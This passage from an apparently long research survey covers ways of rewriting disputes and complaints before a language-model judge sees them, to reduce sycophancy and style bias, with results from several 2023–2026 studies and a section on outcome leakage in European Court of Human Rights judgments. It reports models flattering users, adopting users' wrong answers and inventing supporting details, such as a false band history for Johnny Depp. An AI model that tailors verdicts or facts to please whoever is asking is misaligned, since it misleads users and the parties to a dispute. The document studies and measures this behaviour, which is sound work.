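2. Replace "I", "we" and "our" with a role name, such as "the buyer".
3. Remove expressions of certainty, such as "obviously" or "I'm convinced that".
4. Turn the writer's main assertion into an open question.
5. Give the model judge only the facts, the question and the rule.

Suppose the buyer of the office chairs sends a model the same complaint as before, with a demand at the end: "They lured our agent in with a price of 480 dollars and slapped on 35 for delivery when it was too late to back out. Our limit was 500 dollars and they have taken 515. It's a swindle. I'm absolutely sure this order broke our limit, so tell them to cancel it."

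| Step | What changes | What the judge no longer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Separate facts from opinions | "Lured", "slapped on", "swindle" and the demand to cancel disappear | That the buyer accuses the seller of deceit, and what the buyer wants done |
| Use role names | "Our agent" becomes "the buyer's agent" | That the buyer is the one asking |
| Remove certainty | "I'm absolutely sure" disappears | How confident the buyer is |
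| Ask an open question | "This order broke our limit" becomes "Did the order exceed the limit?" | Which answer the buyer wants |
| Pass on only the result | The original message stays with the rewriter | The buyer's exact words, which might expose a mistake in the rewriting |

The judge then receives the rule and this text:

> According to the buyer, the seller offered the chairs for 480 dollars and added 35 dollars for delivery once the buyer's agent could no longer back out. The agent's limit for office chairs was 500 dollars. The seller charged 515 dollars in total. Did the order exceed the limit?

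The rewrite is meant to hide who is asking, but an accusation of deceit may matter to the verdict. "Lured" and "swindle" are insults, but they also allege that the seller misled the agent on purpose. Under a rule against misleading prices, that allegation would be central, and the rewriter should keep it in plain words ("the buyer alleges that the seller misled the agent deliberately"). The rewriter, like the author of any record, therefore has to know the rule to decide what to keep.

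The third step should remove expressions of confidence about the verdict but keep expressions of doubt about the facts. If the buyer had written "I think the charge came up after we confirmed, but I wasn't at the screen", the doubt would be evidence about how much the buyer saw.

"Too late to back out" could mean that the agent had confirmed the order or that the seller had sent the chairs. A rewriter who changes it to "after the agent confirmed" has added a fact. The closing question also restricts the case to the spending limit, although the buyer might have a better argument that the agent never agreed to pay for delivery.

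The phrase "according to the buyer" gives the judge a strong hint about who is asking, but without it the buyer's account would look like established fact.

### Removing a wrong hint from a trivia question

The idea of cleaning a prompt before a model answers it goes back to *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023). Weston and Sukhbaatar observed that language models give some weight to almost everything in a prompt, including irrelevant sentences. They told LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an early Meta model, to extract from a user's text "the part that is unbiased and not their opinion" and to list the context and the question separately. The model then answered from the cleaned text alone.

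In one example, a user asked which American actor also plays in the band Dogstar and added, "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." The model agreed and invented a history for Depp in the band. When it removed the user's guess before answering, it correctly named Keanu Reeves.

Weston and Sukhbaatar ran several versions of the method on 200 trivia prompts that contained such comments.

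| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question with the user's comment | 62.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
| The cleaned text together with the original | 74.5% |
| The cleaned text only | 80.3% |
| The question with no comment added | 82.0% |

Leaving the original in view lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points, which is a good reason for the fifth step. The instruction to be unbiased helped much less when the user suggested a wrong answer, which is when it was most needed. In that case, the model with the instruction was right 38% of the time, compared with 82% when the prompt contained no suggestion.

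Cleaning also removed correct hints. When the user suggested the right answer, the model normally did better than with no hint, but it lost this advantage with the cleaned text. The rewriter had no information about which hints were right, so it could not keep only those.

Weston and Sukhbaatar also asked the model to comment on arguments that the user claimed to like, dislike or have written. GPT-4 scored each comment for objectivity out of 5, giving the most points to comments with a neutral tone. The average was 2.23 with the user's opinion in the prompt, 3.0 without it and 3.82 after cleaning. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that the cleaning toned down the arguments themselves. This could be a serious error for a model judge. If the question is whether an email was abusive, a judge given a toned-down version would not be judging the email that was sent, so the rewriter should quote any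 passage whose wording is in dispute.

### Asking instead of telling

In *Ask Don't Tell* (February 2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues tested which parts of the rewriting matter. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

The experiment used 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether pineapple is an acceptable pizza topping in Italian cuisine and whether shorter hospital stays after major surgery lead to better recovery. Each question was also rewritten as ten claims. Two were plain statements, one for each answer. The other eight said that "I" or "the user" believed, or was convinced of, one of the two answers. That made 11 variants of each question and 440 prompts.

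GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every prompt ten times, in 150 to 200 words. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each answer from 0 to 3 on excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, tailoring the answer to the user's preferences and seeking approval. The highest total was 11 out of a possible 15 and the median was 1, so most answers were only slightly sycophantic.

Dubois and colleagues report their results as coefficients from a statistical model that controls for the topic, the answering model, the grader and the length of the answer. Each coefficient measures, in log-odds rather than points on the 15-point scale, how far one kind of prompt is from the average of all the kinds in the same comparison. If two coefficients differ by d, the odds that an answer scores above any given mark differ by a factor of e^d.

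Questions had a coefficient of −2.93 and claims had one of 0.59, a difference of 3.52. The odds of exceeding any given mark were therefore about 34 times higher for a claim than for a question. Part of this gap may come from the grading, because an open question states no opinion for the reply to agree with.

Among the claims, plain statements had a coefficient of −0.14, beliefs 0.72 and convictions 0.82. Most of the increase came from presenting the claim as someone's belief, and "convinced" added only slightly more. In the third step, deleting "I believe that" is therefore probably more useful than softening "I'm convinced" to "I believe". Claims attributed to "I" had a coefficient of 0.88, and those attributed to "the user" had 0.66.

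### One prompt or two models

Dubois and colleagues then used rewriting as a remedy. In the one-prompt version, the answering model had to rewrite the claim as a question without pronouns and then answer it. In the two-model version, a separate model wrote the question and passed it to the answering model. For comparison, the answering model repeated the claim unchanged, with or without an instruction to respond "without being sycophantic". They also tested changing only "I" to "the user".

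The last column below illustrates the coefficients by showing how many answers would exceed a threshold with each remedy if half exceeded it without any.

| Prompts | Remedy | Coefficient | Answers above the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | None | 1.13 | 50% |
| All claims | Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 35% |
| All claims | Rewrite as a question, one prompt | 0.16 | 27% |
| All claims | Rewrite as a question, separate model | −0.55 | 16% |
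| Claims with "I" | None | 1.42 | 50% |
| Claims with "I" | Change "I" to "the user" | 1.19 | 44% |
| Claims with "I" | Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.73 | 33% |

Turning the claim into a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, even when the model rewrote the claim and answered it in one prompt. Using a separate model for the rewriting worked better still, probably because the answering model never saw the original claim. This agrees with Weston and Sukhbaatar's results and with Christian and Mazor's finding that a fresh copy of the model judges a cleaned case more reliably.

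Replacing only the first-person pronoun with "the user" achieved little. But "the user" still refers to the person the model is answering, so the change does not hide who is asking. A role name such as "the buyer" might work better, as long as the judge does not know that the buyer sent the message. Dubois and colleagues did not test such names.

Some rewritten questions still showed which side the writer was on. The rewriter turned "Lionel Messi is not the greatest footballer of all time" into "Is Lionel Messi not the greatest footballer of all time?", but it dropped the "not" from a claim about hospital stays. In the chairs dispute, the buyer's message might become "Did the order exceed the limit?" and the seller's "Did the order not exceed the limit?" The system should use the same form of question for both parties.

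The experiment did not involve a rule or a factual record, and its questions had no correct answers, so it shows that rewriting made the answers less sycophantic, but not that it made them more accurate. The choice of model mattered almost as much as the best remedy, since GPT-4o's coefficient was 1.56 higher than GPT-5's. The two graders also differed by 1.44 on the same answers. The ranking of the remedies is therefore more informative than the amount of sycophancy in any one condition.

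The UK AI Security Institute's plain-language summary of *Ask Don't Tell* advises developers to tell the model to rephrase the input as a question before responding. It also advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead of writing "I believe X is true". Users can easily follow this advice, but a party who wants to win a dispute has little reason to. A system for deciding disputes should therefore rewrite the messages itself, and using a separate model to do so seems worth the extra cost.

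### Third-person stories and one-word verdicts

A story about a quarrel is harder to neutralise than a one-line claim. Cheng and colleagues tested models on Reddit conflicts told from both sides. They tried several remedies, including rewriting the prompts from the first person into the third, and describe the results as mixed.

The first two rows of the next table cover 2,000 posts whose readers had blamed the poster. They show how much more often, in percentage points, models validated the poster's feelings or accepted the poster's framing than human commenters did. The last two rows cover the paired stories and give plain percentages. Each cell shows the figure before and after the change to the third person.

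| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the teller, compared with people | 76 → 32 | 58 → 34 | 51 → 34 |
| Accepted the teller's framing, compared with people | 34 → 41 | 35 → 44 | 40 → 44 |
| Cleared both tellers in one-word verdicts | 40% → 35% | 68% → 64% | 67% → 68% |
| Accepted both tellers' framing in longer replies | 74% → 25% | 80% → 3% | 80% → 4% |

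When questions were put in the third person, the models comforted people who had behaved badly much less often. They also challenged those people's assumptions slightly less often, and their verdicts hardly changed. In the paired stories, the longer replies became far less likely to accept both tellers' framings, but Llama-3.3-70B still cleared both tellers in about two thirds of pairs. A reader who saw only the more detached explanations might think the verdicts had improved too.

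One likely reason is that the rewriting kept the teller's choice of facts. If the teller left out what provoked the other person, changing "I" to "she" does not add it.

Some models also seemed to treat the person in the story as the one asking. In a set of general requests for advice, Qwen and DeepSeek sometimes called that person "you" in their replies, although the text was in the third person.

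### A judge called Andrew

Third-person wording can describe the model instead of the user. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) told models, "You are Andrew", and asked for Andrew's opinion, without rewriting the user's messages. They took the idea from research on people who talk to themselves in the third person to gain distance from a problem.

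Hong and colleagues ran a debate test in which each model had to defend a position for five replies while the user repeated the same sentence of disagreement. They measured the average number of replies before the model abandoned the position. They compared the Andrew prompt with one that called the same independent thinker "you".

| Model | "You" | "Andrew" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.10 | 4.02 |
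| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.81 | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.90 | 4.83 |
| o3-mini | 4.95 | 4.95 |

The small models improved greatly, but the stronger ones already held out for almost all five replies. The paper's headline gain of 63.8% appears to be Qwen2.5-7B's increase from 0.83 replies with an ordinary prompt to 4.02, divided by the maximum of five.

The effect also depended on the task. There was no clear trend when the user's questions contained false assumptions. When they contained stereotypes, an explicit instruction worked better than the name. GPT-4o held out for 2.97 replies with the instruction and 1.78 with the name Andrew.

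*FIGS* points out that the user in this test never offers a valid reason to change position, so the scoring counts any change as a failure. A model that ignored everyone would get a perfect score. Ignoring the parties is tolerable for a judge working from a closed record, but not when a party corrects a date while someone is still gathering the facts. A rewriter can deal more directly with objections that are repeated without reasons. "I do not agree with your argument" contains no fact about the dispute, so the first step deletes it however often the user sends it.

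### Considering the opposite assumption

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, leave the user's words in place and have the model consider how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. They published the method in April 2026 together with a measure of sycophancy. For a yes-or-no question, the measure is

S = log₁₀ [P(yes | user suggests yes) / P(yes | user suggests no)],

with a tiny constant added to both probabilities to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 0 means that the suggestion makes no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model answers "yes" ten times as often when the user suggests it. Unlike the rubric in *Ask Don't Tell*, this measure does not need another model to grade the answers.

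On 500 Reddit conflicts, Mistral Large 3 had an average score of 0.52 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.13. Suggestions phrased as questions generally had less effect than statements, but they could still change verdicts. With questions such as "Isn't OP certainly the asshole?" (OP is the original poster), Mistral scored 0.563, meaning it blamed the poster about 3.7 times as often as when the question leaned the other way. So a rewriter who produces "Wasn't the order over the limit?" has not finished the fourth step.

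The remedy is a prompt with ten worked examples. The model has to:

- consider what the user's statement suggests
- say what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite
- decide which answer general knowledge supports
- say what it would answer if it ignored the user
- give a final answer

Bhalla and Gligorić tested this on questions from debate websites. When the user sounded fairly sure, Llama 4 Scout's sycophancy score fell from 0.97 to 0.07. Simply telling Llama not to be sycophantic made it more sycophantic. The five steps had a side effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored −0.374 when the user sounded certain. This means it said "yes" less than half as often when the user suggested "yes" as when the user suggested "no". Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37.

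Considering the opposite may not have caused the improvement. Without the five steps, the models had to answer immediately with one word, so some of the benefit may come from being able to reason first. In five of the ten printed examples, the user says a claim is false, but the worked answer begins by stating that the user suggests it is true. The models may have learned from the examples to disregard the user's statement, whatever it was.

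Cheng and colleagues found some independent support for the idea. GPT-4o accepted the framing of posters who were at fault more often than humans did, but telling it to generate two opposite perspectives cut the gap from 34 to 16 points. After the query is rewritten, a model judge could set out the best case for each answer to the open question before choosing one.

### Resisting the user and listening to evidence

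A remedy for sycophancy could also make a judge less responsive to evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026) argues that sycophancy and responsiveness to evidence are hard to separate. In this view, a model that accepts a user's mistaken claim is learning from the prompt as it normally does, but giving the claim too much weight.

The paper compares models on factual questions with a suggested answer from either the user or a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the credible source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. In half of the questions, the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong, so refusing to change was often a mistake, and Opus 5's lower rate with users does not by itself make it the better judge.

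Prompting the models to resist the user also made them less likely to follow credible sources. Across the frontier models, the drop in yielding to the user and the drop in following credible sources had a correlation of 0.87. In two small open models, the researchers zeroed 1,000 internal weights selected only for their role in sycophancy. The models then accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources, though their general abilities hardly changed.

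Bhalla and Gligorić tested whether a model given their five-step prompt still responds to evidence. They had Claude Sonnet write evidence for and against each of 100 debate questions. With the prompt and a user who suggested "yes", the model answered "yes" 42 to 43% of the time without evidence, 57 to 59% with supporting evidence and 28 to 32% with opposing evidence, so it still responded to evidence. But they did not report how much the same evidence changed the model's answers without the five steps, so the prompt may still have weakened the response. They also tested only one model, which had written the evidence itself.

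The October experiments did not test rewriting, which changes what the judge reads but not its weights or instructions. The objection therefore has less force against rewriting, but rewriting can remove evidence before the judge sees it. If the buyer writes "our IT manager checked the log and says the charge wasn't on the page", a careless rewriter might discard the sentence as opinion. A tester can check for this by adding a decisive fact to a message and seeing whether it survives the rewriting and changes the verdict.

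The rewriter must also preserve the source of each claim. The October paper reports that models gave more weight to false answers from apparently credible sources than to false answers the user gave as their own. When a user said that a lookup tool had returned an answer, most models followed that answer almost as often as when the tool returned it directly. A judge may therefore trust a buyer who writes "the log shows" nearly as much as it would trust the log. The rewriter should state that the buyer reports this and that nobody has checked it, or the system should obtain the log.

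### The facts that only the other side has

Rewriting leaves a one-sided set of facts one-sided. Suppose that all five steps work perfectly and that the seller submits a message as well. The restatement of that message might read:

> According to the seller, the order page listed a delivery charge of 35 dollars under the price of 480 dollars before the buyer's agent confirmed. The agent's limit for office chairs was 500 dollars. Did the order exceed the limit?

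This text is as calm and as faithful to its source as the buyer's text, but the two contradict each other on when the delivery charge appeared. If the limit includes delivery, a judge with no sycophancy could therefore find a breach based on one text but not the other.

Let x_b and x_s be the two parties' messages and N the rewriting. The judge is certain to treat the parties alike only if N(x_b) = N(x_s), which requires both parties to have reported the same facts. Giving the judge both restatements together would show where they conflict, but someone would still have to check the log to find out which is true.

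The method is safest when the parties disagree only about what a rule means. If both accept that the page listed the delivery charge, the rewriter can reduce either message to "Does a limit of 500 dollars on office chairs include delivery?", which can be answered without relying on either party's account of the order.

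## Consumer complaints rewritten into one standard style before a decision

Two customers with the same grievance against a bank will describe it differently. One may write four polite paragraphs in date order, and the other a single block of text with spelling mistakes. Vocabulary, grammar and politeness vary with age, education and social status, and changing "I" to "the customer" leaves most of these differences in place. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested whether such differences affect a model's decisions, and whether rewriting every complaint into one plain style removes the effect.

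### Thirty-six versions of each complaint

The complaints came from the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Both models were instructed to keep every fact, allegation and request. The main test used 1,000 complaints that were new to the study. Priest fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before running the test.

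Three systems then decided whether each complaint deserved no action, a correction without payment, or money. Each of the two GPT models judged the versions it had written. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of generating text, judged both sets. Priest counted Jev as awarding money when its probability for that option passed a threshold. Priest set this threshold so that Jev awarded money as often as the GPT model did on the same texts.

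These systems had no settled record. The prompt asked them to decide from the customer's account alone whether the bank had made an error, so they had to find the facts as well as judge them. Nobody knows the right decision in these cases, so the study measures consistency rather than accuracy.

### Group gaps and individual instability

A *group gap* is the average difference in outcome between two kinds of writer. *Individual instability* is the chance that two versions of the same complaint get different decisions. Let D(c, k) be 1 if a system awards money for complaint c in style k, and 0 if it does not. Then

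group gap = average over all complaints of [D(c, college) − D(c, high school)]

instability = P(D(c, k) ≠ D(c, k′)).

Opposite changes in outcome cancel out in the group gap, but the instability counts both. Suppose that, out of 100 complaints, five win money only in the college version and another five only in the high-school version. The group gap is then zero, even though the writing style decided the outcome of ten complaints.

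Priest found that complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people did slightly better, but every gap in monetary awards was within half a percentage point. The largest was GPT-4o-mini's education gap, at 0.47 points. Decisions on individual complaints varied much more.

| System | Two versions get different decisions about money | The 36 versions are not unanimous | A version that wins money would lose it in another style |
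|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% | 28% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% | 11–19% |

The last column follows from Priest's figures. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to 8.6% of versions. In 3.8% of pairs, one version won and the other lost. A version picked at random from each pair would be the winner in half of those cases, or 1.9% of all pairs. Dividing 1.9 by 8.6 shows that when a version won, its partner lost 22% of the time. The 3.8% looks harmless mainly because most complaints win no money in any style.

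Little of this instability seems to come from prejudice against a way of writing. Priest broke down the variation in Jev's probability of payment between versions of the same complaint. Effects of the writer's profile that appeared with both rewriting models made up only 1.6% of it. Another 47% depended on which model rewrote the complaint, and 12% on chance and the order of the options. The remaining 39% or so came mostly from the wording of individual rewrites, though it may include profile effects that only one rewriting model produced. A company that replaces its rewriting model could therefore change more decisions than it would by removing all signs of customers' education from their complaints.

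### One plain style for everyone

The group gaps were mostly associated with delivery, such as vocabulary and politeness, so Priest tried to standardise the delivery. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 36 versions of 500 complaints in plain, polite English with the events in date order. Priest instructed the model to preserve each claim's strength and certainty. GPT-4o-mini and Jev then judged the standardised texts.

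On a scale where no action counts as 0, a correction as 1 and money as 2, GPT-4o-mini's education gap fell from 0.031 to 0.002 (94%) after complaints were rewritten into one standard style, and its status gap fell from 0.024 to 0.003 (87%). The gaps in monetary awards shrank less, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and only from 0.80 to 0.42 for status.

Jev's bias, however, reversed after standardisation. It had favoured older and college-educated styles by 0.015 and 0.008, and it then favoured younger and high-school styles by 0.012 and 0.007. The standardised texts kept some of the original differences in vocabulary, which might explain why a gap survives but not obviously why it changes direction. A company that tested the rewriter with GPT-4o-mini and then used it with Jev would have mistakenly believed it had removed a bias, when it had introduced a new one.

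Rewriting complaints into one standard style did not make individual decisions detectably more stable with either system. Each rewrite is a new paraphrase, so 36 versions of a complaint become 36 different texts in the same style. Priest also tried three standard styles and took a majority vote. The share of pairs with different decisions about money fell from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev, at three times the cost.

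GPT-4o-mini had judged the original versions on 19 October and the standardised ones on 21 October, so a change to the model in between could have looked like an effect of the rewriting. Priest therefore had both versions of 100 complaints judged again on a single day. GPT-4o-mini repeated its earlier decision on 97% of identical texts, which is good evidence that the model had not changed. But the reductions in the education and status gaps, 0.004 and 0.026, both had margins of error that included zero. The earlier decisions on the same 100 complaints were just as inconclusive, so the sample was probably too small, though Jev's reversal did reappear.

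Standardisation also made the complaints more formal and less emotional. Distress can suggest that a customer is vulnerable, and some regulators expect firms to notice vulnerable customers. Priest recommends giving the standardised text only to the automated judge and keeping the original for the file and for human review.

### Deliberate changes to the facts

A rewriter could also close the gaps by deleting the facts that distinguish a good complaint from a bad one. To check for this, Priest used *positive controls*, deliberate changes that ought to affect the decision. In 200 complaints, GPT-4o-mini added a specific bank error with a dollar loss and a document to prove it. It also produced weakened copies, in which the customer had made the mistake or had agreed to the terms. If the rewriting keeps the facts, the strengthened and weakened copies should be as far apart after it as before:

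retention = (strengthened − weakened, after rewriting) / (strengthened − weakened, before rewriting).

Retention was 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.02 for Jev, so standardisation preserved almost all of their sensitivity to these facts. The controls also show that the small style gaps were not due to the systems ignoring the text. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference between strengthened and weakened complaints was 49 times its largest style gap.

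But these facts are easy to notice, and a rewriter that keeps "the bank took 400 dollars by mistake and I have the letter" might still drop "the clerk told me they would waive the fee". Besides changing the facts, the edits made the weakened complaints sound less confident and less coherent.

### Two auditors who disagree

Priest checked more directly with a *fidelity audit*, in which auditors compare each original with its rewrite and list the factual differences. The auditors were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, neither of which had rewritten or decided any complaint. They were not shown the decisions, and they marked a difference as material if it could reasonably change the remedy. To qualify, each had to flag at least 80% of a set of complaints that had been strengthened or weakened, and they flagged 99% and 98%.

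At least one auditor found a material change in 6.5% of the standardised texts, and both did in 0.2%. Of the rewrites in the 36 styles, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. At least one flagged 13.2%, and both flagged 1.8%. The auditors agreed on 84.5% of the styled rewrites in the sample, but most of these were rewrites that neither flagged. Two auditors flagging at random at the same rates would have agreed on roughly 82%.

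The true rate of changed facts may lie outside the range between "both" and "at least one", because both auditors can miss the same change or object to the same harmless one. Even if one of the two was always right, the figures do not show which. If Claude Opus 5.5 was right, rewriters changed a material fact in 3.3% of the styled versions and GPT-5.2 missed nearly half of those changes. If GPT-5.2 was right, the true rate was 11.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 missed about 85% of the changes. The qualifying test cannot settle this, since both auditors found almost all of the obvious changes.

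The qualifying test also used only additions and alterations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that models are much worse at noticing omissions, which leave no sentence in the text for the judge to check. They took accurate medical notes and removed, added or altered one fact in each. A model then scored the notes against a transcript of the consultation. Across eight judge setups, it ranked the accurate note above the flawed one in 79 to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, the figure was only 50 to 63%, where chance is 50%.

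Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped to detect omissions. A pipeline built this way flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the accurate ones. A single prompt with the same procedure and more room to reason flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so even the more sensitive method missed most omissions. Priest's auditors also had to list omitted facts, which may have helped them, but the study did not measure how many they missed.

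The factual changes that the auditors could detect do not seem to explain the instability. When Priest excluded every rewrite that either auditor had flagged or whose dollar amounts differed, GPT-4o-mini still gave different decisions about money in 4.7% of pairs, compared with 5.0% among all versions of the same complaints.

### What summaries lose

Unlike a standardised complaint, which can be as long as the original, a summary has to leave something out. The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in which a model summarised transcripts of asylum interviews. Specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The remaining summaries saved some caseworkers little time because they did not show where in the transcript each statement came from.

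Pawar and colleagues noticed that any one model's summary of an insurance or domain-name dispute might miss something important. They had three models summarise each dispute and told one of the three, GPT-4o-mini, to merge the results in line with the majority. This should remove invented facts that appear in only one summary, but it may also remove real ones. Keeping every fact that appears in any summary and checking each against the source would be a safer way to catch omissions.

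An incomplete summary can easily be mistaken for a good one. In an example from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark for court work, a summary correctly said that a contract was void because the person who signed it lacked the capacity to decide, but it left out the lower court's reasoning and the Supreme Court's answer to it. Experts rejected the summary, but the model Qwen3.5-9B accepted it.

The facts a summary leaves out can depend on who it is for. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models summarise 200 Swiss court decisions for different readers. Summaries for a party's lawyer included fewer of the facts than summaries for a judge or for no particular reader. The prompts for the lawyers' summaries asked for facts that supported the client's arguments, so the models were partly following instructions. But Cho and colleagues warn that a model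 could also infer a user's role from earlier conversations. If the office-chair buyer's assistant restates the complaint, it may choose facts that favour the buyer even if nobody asks it to.

Restating accounts can also introduce gender bias, even when the originals differ only in the person's gender. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people, made a male and a female version of each, and had language models from 2024 summarise them. Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference.

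Restatements can also obscure who was responsible. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had models turn 2,000 news articles into summaries and into stories told by an assigned narrator. The summaries often dropped the source of a claim, presenting something the police had said as fact. The stories hid who had committed a harmful act about six times as often as the summaries, which rarely did so. In one story, a conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", with no indication in that sentence of who allegedly committed it.

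Claim-by-claim checks of the stories missed this kind of distortion because the sentence contradicts nothing in the article. Among 562 stories with no contradiction, at least one model judge found distorted responsibility in 34%, though two judges agreed on only 27 stories. Pairs of judges disagreed roughly 66% of the time when the distortion concerned the perpetrator, and roughly 3% of the time when it did not. The parties to a dispute are usually arguing about responsibility, so auditors may be least reliable where a mistake matters most.

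### Testing a restatement step

A tester can adapt Priest's design to any system that restates an account before a model judges it. For the office chairs, the test could run as follows.

1. Submit the same text several times and count how often the verdict changes. This measures chance.
2. Restate the buyer's message twice in the same style and once in another style, then compare the verdicts. These *paraphrase controls* separate the effect of style from the effect of any rewording. In Priest's study, 9.1% of Jev's probability moved to a different option between two paraphrases in the same style and 9.2% between paraphrases in different styles, compared with 2.1% when Jev judged an identical text again.
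3. Change a fact in the message before restating it. "The page showed the charge before the agent confirmed" might become "after the agent confirmed". The verdict should change as much as it does without the restatement. Some of the changes should be inconspicuous, and some should delete a fact.
4. Have auditors list the facts in each original and look for every one in the restatement, then check the restatement for anything new. They should also check who did what, and who is the source of each claim.
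5. Report the group gaps and the instability separately for every model that will act as judge.

The auditors should not see the verdicts. If they know that a restatement changed the outcome, they will probably look harder for an altered fact in it, and changed facts will then seem to explain more of the instability than they do.

The tester should also give the auditors restatements with planted errors and others known to be accurate. If they flag a share f of the real restatements, a share s of those with planted errors and a share a of the accurate ones, the estimated true rate is

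t = (f − a) / (s − a).

If an auditor flags 6% of the real restatements, catches half of the planted errors and wrongly flags 2% of the accurate texts, the estimated true error rate is about 8%. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so the planted errors have to include subtle omissions. Where the auditors disagree, a person should read both the original complaint and the restatement.

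It is also better to use different models for rewriting and judging. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the model that had edited their dilemmas off the panel of judges, in case it favoured its own text. In Priest's study, GPT-4o-mini wrote half of the styled versions, all of the standardised texts and the deliberate edits, and was also one of the judges. The separate auditors only partly made up for this.

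Finally, the original complaint and every draft of the rewrite should stay on file. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) discusses a model that adds invented evidence to a witness statement, and says the police should list the faulty draft among the unused material in the case even if someone corrects the statement before it is final. A buyer who loses the dispute over the chairs should likewise be able to see how the rewriter changed the complaint.

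## European Court of Human Rights judgments: facts written by those who decide

Someone who rewrites a customer's complaint doesn't usually know who will win. A court that writes up the facts after making its decision does. *Outcome leakage* happens when knowledge of the verdict affects the statement of facts. Write E for the evidence and F(E, v) for the statement that an author would write knowing the verdict v. The statement is neutral only if

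F(E, breach) = F(E, no breach).

Nobody can check directly whether a real court's verdict influenced how it wrote the facts, because the court writes up each case with only one verdict. The European Court of Human Rights has published thousands of judgments, which researchers have used for an indirect test. If a program predicts verdicts much better from the Court's account of the facts than from documents written before the decision, the verdict may have influenced that account.

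### How a Strasbourg judgment is built

The Court hears complaints that a European state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, describe the main parts of a judgment:

- the procedure before the Court
- the facts, which cover the circumstances of the case and the relevant national law
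- the law, with the parties' arguments and the Court's reasons
- the operative provisions, which announce whether the state violated the Convention

The Court itself writes the circumstances of each case. Aletras and colleagues warn that its wording may be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome", but give three reasons to think the danger is limited. The Court has few powers to investigate and mostly relies on facts that national courts have already found. It has to appear impartial, so it is unlikely to omit a crucial event. And the parties rarely dispute the circumstances, only their legal significance.

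These are good reasons to trust that the facts are true, but weaker reasons to trust that the emphasis is fair. A government can accept every sentence and still object to what the Court emphasizes. The parties to an English case stated can also comment on a draft, whereas the government gets no draft judgment to comment on.

### Predicting verdicts that already existed

Aletras and colleagues collected 584 cases about inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The court had found a violation in half of them, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Without any built-in legal rules, their program learned which short sequences of words and which clusters of related words went with each verdict. It was right in 79% of cases on average when it combined the circumstances section with the word clusters. The circumstances section alone gave 76% and the law section 62%,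 though many cases had no law section.

They suggested that this supports legal realism, the theory that judges respond more to the facts of a case than to legal rules. But the circumstances might also predict the verdict because the Court wrote them to fit it. A more basic problem was that the text given to the program still contained arguments by the Court that referred to the outcome, according to Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*.

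In 2023, Medvedeva and McBride extended the criticism to the whole field, arguing that relatively few studies of "judgment prediction" predict future judgments. Most classify texts that a court published with its decision, whereas forecasting a decision requires using only information available before it was made.

### The same cases before the decision

The Strasbourg court publishes some suitable documents, called *communicated cases*. It sends one when it wants a government to answer a complaint, often years before the judgment. Each summarises the applicant's account and puts questions to the government. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues) describes a public website that uses these documents to forecast pending cases, with an accuracy of around 70%.

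In the 2021 study, Medvedeva and colleagues trained the same kinds of program on communicated cases and on the facts from the final judgments in those same cases. The table gives the results for one of their three programs, a language model called H-BERT. The score averages how well it identified violations and non-violations, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.5.

| Year of decision | Training cases | Test cases | Score from communicated cases | Score from judgment facts |
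|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 640 | 447 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 2017 | 976 | 503 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 2018 | 1,386 | 519 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2019 | 1,806 | 540 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 2,264 | 509 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

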